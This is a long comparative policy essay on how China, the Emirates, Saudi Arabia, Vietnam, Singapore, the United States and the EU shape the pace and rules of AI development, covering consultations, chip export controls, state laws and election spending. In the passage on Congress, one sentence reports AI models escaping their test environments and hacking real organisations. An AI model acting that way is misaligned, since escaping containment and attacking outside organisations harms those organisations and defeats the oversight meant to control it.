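In a later article, *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, from legal experts, and from research institutes connected to the industry ministry. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, also attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to the consultation.

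In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Zhang (2024) puts more weight on the weak economy and on disputes inside the government. She thinks the final text was a compromise after intense negotiations between the CAC and other agencies, and that the officials who wanted to promote AI won. Relaxing the rules could also show investors that Beijing was friendly to business again after the crackdown.

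The timing supports her account. In late April 2023, while the consultation was still open, the Politburo called for the development of "general artificial intelligence". According to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted it. The CAC approved the final measures on 23 May, thirteen days after the consultation closed. That was enough time to fix particular clauses, but would have been very little for companies to persuade a reluctant regulator to change its whole approach.

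Earlier consultations support her argument. In 2021, during the crackdown, the CAC also asked for comments on its draft rules for recommendation algorithms. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, probably because the antitrust regulator wanted one. Companies had done much better when the government was friendlier to them. The 2017 first draft of China's E-Commerce Law contained eight provisions protecting data, and most of them disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology firms. Companies presumably wanted lighter rules in 2021 as well, so their wishes alone can't explain why they got them only in some years.

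Most likely, the 2023 rules became softer because the leadership had turned towards growth, and the comments helped determine which parts were softened. Outsiders have the strongest claim to the narrower security assessment, because seven scholars had asked for almost exactly what the CAC then did. Companies and lawyers also deserve some credit for the wording on training data, which required someone to explain how developers build these models. The comments probably had much less to do with the new articles promoting chips, shared computing power and public data, which are the responsibility of the planning, science and industry ministries. Those ministries signed the final version but not the draft.

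### AI companions

A rule on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative, went through a similar process in 2026. Just Security cites an industry estimate that China's market for intelligent companions reached 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in 2025.

The CAC published draft rules in December 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, they applied to AI that imitates a human personality and way of communicating, and they caused heated discussion among Chinese AI developers. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the rules could be a significant new burden for makers of both companions and ordinary chatbots.

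Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, compares it with the draft. The final rule covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", which leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft had also required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency, for example if a user talked about suicide. Companies must now provide help and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but they don't need staff on standby to take over conversations.

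The agencies made the rule stricter for children. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They need a parent's consent for users under 14, and they must build separate modes for different age groups, whereas the draft asked for only one. The agencies also banned content that could lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

Companies probably got most of what they cared about. According to a forecast that Just Security quotes, people aged 18 to 24 will make up about 65% of the market by 2027, so companies should be able to afford losing children as customers for virtual partners. Protecting children is also popular and doesn't conflict with the leadership's plans for AI. It's hard to say whether parents persuaded the agencies to go further or officials decided to do so on their own, because the public record covers the industry's side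 much more than the parents'.

ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* points out that pushing back against the government is part of a compliance manager's job at a Chinese firm, which foreigners sometimes find odd. In one of the article's examples, officials demanded that developers keep a blacklist of data sources and train on nothing from them, but the demand disappeared from later drafts.

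### When Chinese officials answer citizens

Experiments are better than case histories like Sheehan's at showing what makes officials respond. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests to the governments of 2,103 Chinese counties, asking for help in getting welfare payments. They randomly varied the wording. Some counties received only the request, while others also received a threat to organise collective action, a threat to complain to a higher level of government, or a statement that the writer was a loyal, long-standing party member.

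About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Both threats made an answer considerably more likely, but professing party loyalty did not. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply in public. Because the researchers assigned the wording at random, the difference must come from the threats rather than the kind of person who makes them.

County welfare payments are very different from national AI policy. County officials who ignore a complaint may get into trouble with their superiors, but the Politburo has no superiors. Chen and colleagues also measured replies, which take much less effort than a new policy. Still, the result fits the history of the delivery riders, who were numerous, angry and already going on strike. No comparable group of victims supports people who worry about losing control of a future AI system. Workers who lose their jobs to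 AI would be such a group, and the government already promises in its current five-year plan to monitor AI's effects on employment.

Kornreich (2019), in *Authoritarian Responsiveness*, studied China's national health reform. The government put a draft online in October 2008 and received tens of thousands of comments in a month. Kornreich classified a sample of the comments and compared the requests in them with officials' revisions to the draft. He found signs that the revisions followed the comments, including those from health care workers. This case is closer to AI rule-making, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because officials may have wanted the same changes anyway, or learned about the problems directly from hospitals.

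A government that wants its reform to work has good reason to listen to the people who will carry it out, such as the health workers in Kornreich's study. In AI those people are mostly company engineers and managers, so a similar process would favour companies over chatbot users, as it apparently did in 2023. Repeating the study on the AI rules would be difficult without access to the comments that the CAC received.

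### What people in China think of AI

Chinese leaders may also be under little public pressure to slow AI down because most people seem to like it. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 39% agreed in the United States, 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. A poll by the public relations firm Edelman in late 2025 found that 87% of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States.

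Democracy doesn't explain the whole difference. In the same Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians were positive about AI, and Edelman found that 67% of Brazilians trusted it. People in countries where living standards have risen quickly may expect more from new technology. Online surveys in China also tend to over-represent urban and better-educated people.

A bigger worry is that people in China may hide their opinions. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They give one group a list of, for example, three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. A second, randomly chosen group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the party. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.0, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

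Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly. In list experiments, which hide individual answers, support was between 50% and 70%. They consider even this an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list either. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

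These experiments measured support for the party, and most people probably find it much less risky to criticise a chatbot. Even if people exaggerated their enthusiasm for AI just as much, by 20 to 40 points, the Ipsos figure for China would fall to between 43% and 63%, still above the American 39%. The gap between the countries is probably real, though it could be much smaller than the surveys suggest. The surveys are a worse guide to how people would answer a politically sensitive question, such as whether the government is developing AI too fast.

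### The limits of public pressure

People in China who wanted slower AI development would have trouble joining together to ask for it. Organisations need official permission to operate, and the police treat unapproved collective action as a threat. Researchers and companies can warn about AI risks, as several of Xi's advisers do, but nobody can run an independent national campaign against the government's AI strategy.

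Censors also influence which complaints become widely known. *Renwu*, the magazine that exposed the treatment of delivery riders, had earlier published an interview with a whistleblower from the start of the pandemic, which censors removed. Anger at two delivery companies was acceptable in 2020, when the party was about to act against technology firms anyway. The CAC can respond quickly to public outcries partly because it monitors online discussion to censor it, so the same agency decides which outcries grow and which to answer.

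The resulting rules protect people from companies much more than from the state. Users can turn off a shopping app's recommendations, for example, but the regulation gives them no similar power over police surveillance.

None of these outcries slowed the development of a frontier model. They were about news feeds, delivery times, fake videos and chatbot companions, and the remedies changed how companies deploy AI. The 2023 draft came closest to affecting frontier development, because its demands on training data and its three-month deadline could have made large models slower and more expensive to build. Companies and their lawyers objected, and the government relaxed both requirements.

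## AI strategy in other centralised states: the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Singapore

China has a ruling party with final authority, but it also has an enormous market, dozens of strong AI labs and a rivalry with the United States. Any of these might explain how it makes AI policy. Smaller centralised states help to separate the effect of political authority from the effects of the other three. Royal families rule the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, a communist party rules Vietnam, and the People's Action Party has won every general election in Singapore since 1959. None of the four has a company at the AI frontier, and all of them depend on foreign chips.

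### The Emirates

Very few people have to agree on AI strategy in the Emirates. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president, makes the final decisions. His brother Sheikh Tahnoun is the national security adviser and controls G42, the country's main AI company. Tahnoun also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council and MGX, an investment fund that G42 set up with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state-owned investment funds. He can therefore help to set the strategy, provide the funding and order the data centres. The Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, only gives advice.

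During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and US governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by a consortium led by G42, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus is planned to have 5 gigawatts of capacity, measured by the electricity its data centres can use. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster built with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. By December 2026, builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and engineers were preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

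The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The deal is a much clearer case of outside input changing a national AI strategy than anything Chinese scientists have achieved, but the Americans did it by bargaining rather than persuasion.

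The chips still took a year to arrive. The agreement reportedly allowed the Emirates 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the first big sale, of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 (Middle East Institute, 2026). The first batch under the agreement arrived in May 2026, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*).

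Just Security had predicted that American officials who disliked the Gulf deals might slow down the licences or add conditions. A risk analyst quoted in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* attributed the delay to the administration having too much else to do. Whichever is right, Sheikh Tahnoun couldn't speed up the process by giving an order. G42 tried to reassure Washington by monitoring its data centres for sudden changes in computing use, which might reveal a customer training a dangerously powerful model.

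In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped most of these licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, need to apply. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, after which they will have to apply again unless they have become American companies. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, but according to The Next Web, the talks reported in 2026 were about American ownership of the company itself. The American government may therefore end up deciding who owns G42, the Emirates' national AI champion.

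The Emirates can also influence Washington. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, couldn't see what the United States got in return for the July rule, since the Emirates appeared to make no new security commitments. The Commerce Department also promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision, and *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment. This doesn't prove the investment affected the rule, but a ruler with a sovereign fund has ways of getting Washington's attention that a Chinese professor doesn't have in Beijing.

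Leber and his colleagues also warned that the July rule had ended limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions of the old licences. The Commerce Department has since closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus in Horinger. The July rule had left restrictions on end uses in force even for approved companies, so the new rule should apply to G42 too. American policy on Emirati computing therefore loosened and then tightened within about four months,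 although the Emirates' own policy had not changed.

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. According to Reuters' sources, officials now expect to spread most of the project's remaining capacity across the country and may put some of it underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned. Gulf rulers had hoped that hosting American AI companies would make Washington more willing to defend them. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that AI was "the mother of all insurance policies", but so far the data centres have also become targets for Iran.

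### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's arrangement is similar. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Humain, the AI company it launched in May 2025. Humain was meant to bring order to AI projects scattered across many bodies, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. The state oil company Aramco now owns 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

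State bodies also lend to each other. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for chips, enough for 25 megawatts of computing, and $373 million is for power lines and substations that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt. Central authority helps with this kind of project because the state can build the grid years before anyone knows whether it will have customers.

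Humain wants more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, but much less is under way. Systems using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, were running by August 2026. In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts more with Nvidia, to be installed from late 2026. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, 6 gigawatts would take very roughly 1.9 million chips. In November 2025, the United States authorised up to 35,000 chips for Humain.

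Saudi Arabia did not get the favourable treatment that the Emirates received in July 2026, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). American officials therefore keep a more direct say over each large Saudi purchase. They can still allow large sales, as they did in November 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to let neighbouring Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to its press release *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

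Money limits Saudi Arabia's AI plans. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reported that the kingdom was reining in spending and that Humain was seeking billions from outside investors and preparing to sell shares. Humain also needs customers. Of the 84 megawatts announced in October, 50 are for an unnamed American company, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Investors and customers can decline to pay for the data centres, even though they can't overrule the crown prince.

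### Vietnam

Vietnam is the closest match to China, with a Communist Party, a Politburo and a legislature that rarely defeats the leadership's bills. Yet it passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2025, when China still had no official draft of one.

In December 2024, Vietnam's Politburo made science and digital technology a national priority through Resolution 57. To Lam, the Communist Party's general secretary, took charge of the committee that supervises the resolution. In June 2025 the National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry that included some rules for AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology then decided that AI needed its own law. It published a draft for comment in the autumn, and the assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence almost unanimously on 10 December. The new law replaced the AI provisions of the June law three weeks before they were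 due to take effect.

This timetable left companies and experts only a few weeks to comment on a long and technical bill. The first draft had four risk levels, much like the European Union's AI Act, with a top level for unacceptable systems. The text still changed, and the final law has three levels and a separate list of prohibited acts. Both the companies and the ministry, which was trying to finish by December, had reason to want a simpler law, and it's hard to tell which mattered more.

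Under the law, providers classify their own systems by risk before releasing them. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, or national security, and providers must have them assessed against technical requirements. Medium-risk systems are those that might mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Providers must notify the ministry about systems at both levels. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated images, audio and video must carry a mark that software can detect. Companies must also report serious incidents. AI used purely for defence and security is exempt, so the law, like Chinese rules, restrains companies more than the state.

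Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, but systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Much also depends on government decrees and the prime minister's list of high-risk systems. Vietnam has shown that a one-party state can write an AI law quickly, but the law's first nine months in force are poor evidence of whether companies will obey it or whether it makes AI safer.

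Vietnam is also a one-party state, so one-party rule can't be what delayed China's AI law. A better explanation is that Vietnam had less to argue about. Its science ministry absorbed the information and communications ministry in March 2025, which put promotion and most regulation of AI under one minister. In China, several powerful agencies share these jobs. Vietnam also has no company comparable to DeepSeek or Alibaba that a strict law might hold back, and its legislators could leave the hardest details to later decrees.

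### Singapore

Singapore is less centralised than the other three states. It holds real elections, opposition parties sit in parliament, and its courts decide commercial disputes independently. But the People's Action Party won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025, so the cabinet can pass nearly any law it wants. It has mostly chosen not to make binding rules for AI developers.

In Singapore, civil servants write guidance and build tests. The government published its Model AI Governance Framework, a guide for companies on using AI responsibly, in 2019. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit with which a company can check its own system. The software tests, for example, whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, and a questionnaire covers how the company manages the system. A company doesn't pass or fail, and it can keep the results private. In 2023 the government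 set up a foundation to develop the toolkit, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among its leading members.

Officials learn a lot about practical testing this way. In a 2025 pilot, they matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, so that the lessons came from real products. The weakness is that developers can refuse to be tested, and the tests also apply to the companies that help write them.

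Singapore is unusually open to foreign experts. In April 2025 it hosted over a hundred researchers from eleven countries, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research, including ways to keep control of powerful systems. The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI, and Xue Lan, the Chinese government adviser. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* has no legal force, and Singapore has no large AI developer of its own that the agreement could slow down.

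Singapore has chosen voluntary AI rules, although it can pass binding ones quickly. In September 2024 the government introduced a bill to ban deepfakes of election candidates, and parliament passed it in about five weeks. The government could presumably make AI Verify compulsory almost as fast if it changed its mind after a serious accident.

Singapore has less control over chips. The American rule of November 2026 also introduced licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials feared that companies were diverting them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Singapore's ministries began consulting the affected firms and American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks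 on AI chip use* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use the chips. By 18 November the two governments had agreed only to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access", according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

The United States relaxed its controls on an absolute monarchy in July and tightened them in November on a country with elections and strong courts. Its decisions seem to depend much more on investment, military ties and the risk of smuggling than on how a country governs itself.

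### The four compared

| | Final authority | Whom it consults | What foreign suppliers can block | Pace the state controls best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | The president, with Sheikh Tahnoun | American partners and officials; G42 | Chips, and potentially G42's access to them after April 2027 | Deployment, especially data centres |
| Saudi Arabia | The crown prince | Chip suppliers, investors, large customers | Chips and part of the money | Deployment, while funds last |
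| Vietnam | The party's Politburo | Ministries, companies, legal experts | Chips and foreign AI models | Rule-making |
| Singapore | The cabinet, subject to elections | Companies, testers, foreign scientists | Chips for firms without American headquarters | Rule-making and deployment |

Quick decisions and easy access to state money appear in some form in all four countries, so central authority probably explains them in China too. China's competition between provinces also requires many large provinces, and its long argument over an AI law seems to require powerful agencies and valuable AI companies. China's size also lets it respond to American chip controls by buying from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are worse and scarce, whereas the Emirates responded to American pressure by giving up Chinese technology.

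None of the four governments controls the pace of frontier AI development. The Gulf states could affect it if American developers train their best models there, but Leber and his colleagues point out that G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American firms. Someone who wanted to slow frontier training in Abu Dhabi might therefore have a better chance of success by approaching the US Commerce Department, which can block the chip exports, than by approaching Sheikh Tahnoun.

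## How the United States and the European Union set AI direction

Congress long ago gave the executive broad powers over exports, so the US Commerce Department could loosen its chip rules for the Emirates in July 2026 and introduce new ones in November. On most other AI questions, a president needs a new law to bind companies. Passing one takes a majority in the House of Representatives and, usually, the support of 60 of the 100 senators. In the meantime, states can pass their own laws, and courts can strike down actions by any of these bodies. Voters choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years.

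The European Union needs agreement from even more parties. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws, but the elected European Parliament and a large majority of the 27 national governments must both accept them.

### What a president can do alone

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, which can bind companies only where an existing law gives them the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports routine, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

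President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later he told his officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on 23 July. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, points out that the plan is only advisory. Three executive orders that Trump signed alongside it do bind federal agencies. They cover "woke" AI in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

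US presidents can speed AI up more easily than they can slow it down. They can shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land for data centres and buy AI for government employees. No statute clearly lets them order an American company to stop training a model, although a president might try to stretch emergency powers that far. Their main tool for slowing AI is export controls, which affect developers in other countries.

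### Whose requests reached the Action Plan

The White House asked the public what the Action Plan should contain and accepted comments until 15 March 2025. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them. Outsiders have no such access to the comments that the Cyberspace Administration of China received on its generative AI rules, so checking whom the government listened to is much easier in the United States than in China.

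The Trump administration did not listen much to individuals. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, individuals sent about 93% of the comments, and about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. Many commenters feared for artists whose work AI companies had used. The plan doesn't mention copyright. In his speech launching it, Trump argued that enforcing copyright too strictly would hold back innovation. Authors and artists could still sue AI companies, and some were already doing so.

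Organisations got more of what they asked for. IAPP compared the plan with 755 comments from companies, charities, universities and other bodies. The plan includes AI education, a stronger power grid and cooperation between government and industry, all of which many had requested. It leaves out a national privacy law and limits on high-risk uses of AI, which were also common requests. Action against "woke" AI became a priority although few had asked for it. The administration seems to have accepted popular requests mostly when it already agreed with them.

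Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* reported that the large developers got nearly everything they had requested except copyright exemptions. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* compared the plan in more detail with the comments of seven companies. The plan proposed the exemptions from environmental review that OpenAI had asked for, and it proposed exploring a nationwide data centre permit under the Clean Water Act, which Meta had requested.

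Dinesh treats these matches as influence, partly because federal agencies have to consider the comments they receive, a duty that applies to binding rules and not to the plan. Other organisations made some of the same requests. IFP found that expanding exemptions from environmental review was a common theme, and that organisations made 156 recommendations about open-source AI, another subject on which Dinesh credits Meta. The Clean Water Act permit is better evidence of influence because it is so specific that officials probably took the idea from industry.

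Google, OpenAI and Meta had all wanted looser export controls, but the plan called for stricter enforcement. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that technology companies broadly favoured light regulation but that Anthropic, unlike most of them, strongly emphasised safety.

One explanation for corporate influence is "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which examined 40 federal consultations about AI. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments, then compared kinds of commenter. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more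 research and law.

This is decent evidence that companies don't get their way by overwhelming officials with citations. It is weaker evidence about how much influence they have, because Tran and colleagues counted sources and did not measure changes to policy. The earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. However, one study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials may cite a comment mainly to protect the rule from a lawsuit.

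Companies also reach officials through lobbying. According to Dinesh, Meta spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying between 2020 and 2025, and Amazon spent $84.5 million, though most of their lobbying was about subjects other than AI. Few citizens take part even in public consultations, which are free to join. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied a 2024 American consultation on open AI models, which drew 326 comments, and similar exercises in Australia and Colombia. They found little sign that any of the three governments responded to the comments.

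### What the states did without Congress

Congress has discussed AI far more than it has legislated on it. One Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines them for industry influence. No comprehensive AI law followed the hearings, though in 2025 Congress passed the narrower Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

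California can partly fill this gap because most of the leading American developers are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them.

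Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 responses, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of these. Wiener drew on the experts' work for a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. The veto therefore delayed supporters by a year and lost them their strictest clauses, which would have required developers to hire auditors and be able to shut a model down.

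New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has since enacted a frontier safety law too.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, but many Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their states' powers, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

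The administration then tried to do something similar without Congress. In its Action Plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give the state certain funds. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. These measures might discourage a state from passing a strict law, but an executive order can't cancel a state law as an act of Congress can.

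The five legislators from New York, Illinois and California who sponsored the state laws don't think these laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, they asked the leading labs to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development, with outsiders checking that the labs followed it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They still wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Their laws require developers to disclose risks but do little to limit how fast developers train new models.

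A member of Congress can also call for mandatory rules but cannot enact them alone. In August, Gottheimer (2026) called for such rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, after AI models had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While the states were asking developers for more caution, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to remove limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as the military.

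Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had made designations under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional because it retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

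The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws, so the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. But they leave other AI companies unsure how safely they can refuse the government. A company might win in court and still lose months of sales, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor in the meantime. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

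Anthropic nevertheless had options that Chinese companies lack. It could sue the military, talk about the case publicly and win part of it. When Zhejiang officials began screening DeepSeek's investors, DeepSeek had no independent court in which to argue that the officials were punishing it for its opinions. But Anthropic's dispute was over how the military could deploy AI, and neither ruling affects how fast anyone develops it.

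### Voters and money in the 2026 midterms

Americans are much less enthusiastic about AI than people in China appear to be. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

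AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (The figure of $250 million in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, also includes cryptocurrency money, which made up most of it.)

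The AI money went to opposing networks. Leading the Future, the largest, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and according to Stan, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are also major donors. The rival network, Public First, gets much of its support from Anthropic and campaigns for stricter rules.

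Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future's money helped defeat Bores, it removed one opponent but didn't get voters to choose a candidate who wanted weaker rules. Other legislators might still fear attracting millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

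After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They put more into safe seats, where money doesn't change who wins but may earn a future legislator's gratitude. Their largest expenditure on a competitive general election was the more than $4 million that Leading the Future's super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

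This doesn't show that AI money repels voters. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, called the election a sweeping win for Democrats, which means many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their ads. Public First's candidates had mixed results too. It helped an Alabama Republican in his primary, but he lost in November. It also opposed a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat backed by another group that wants AI regulation.

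AI also decided few votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that only 1% of respondents in a Republican firm's post-election poll named AI as what drove their vote, the least common answer. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. AI regulation seems popular but not very important to most people. Politicians can therefore ignore it with little risk, at least until AI becomes a bigger part of people's lives.

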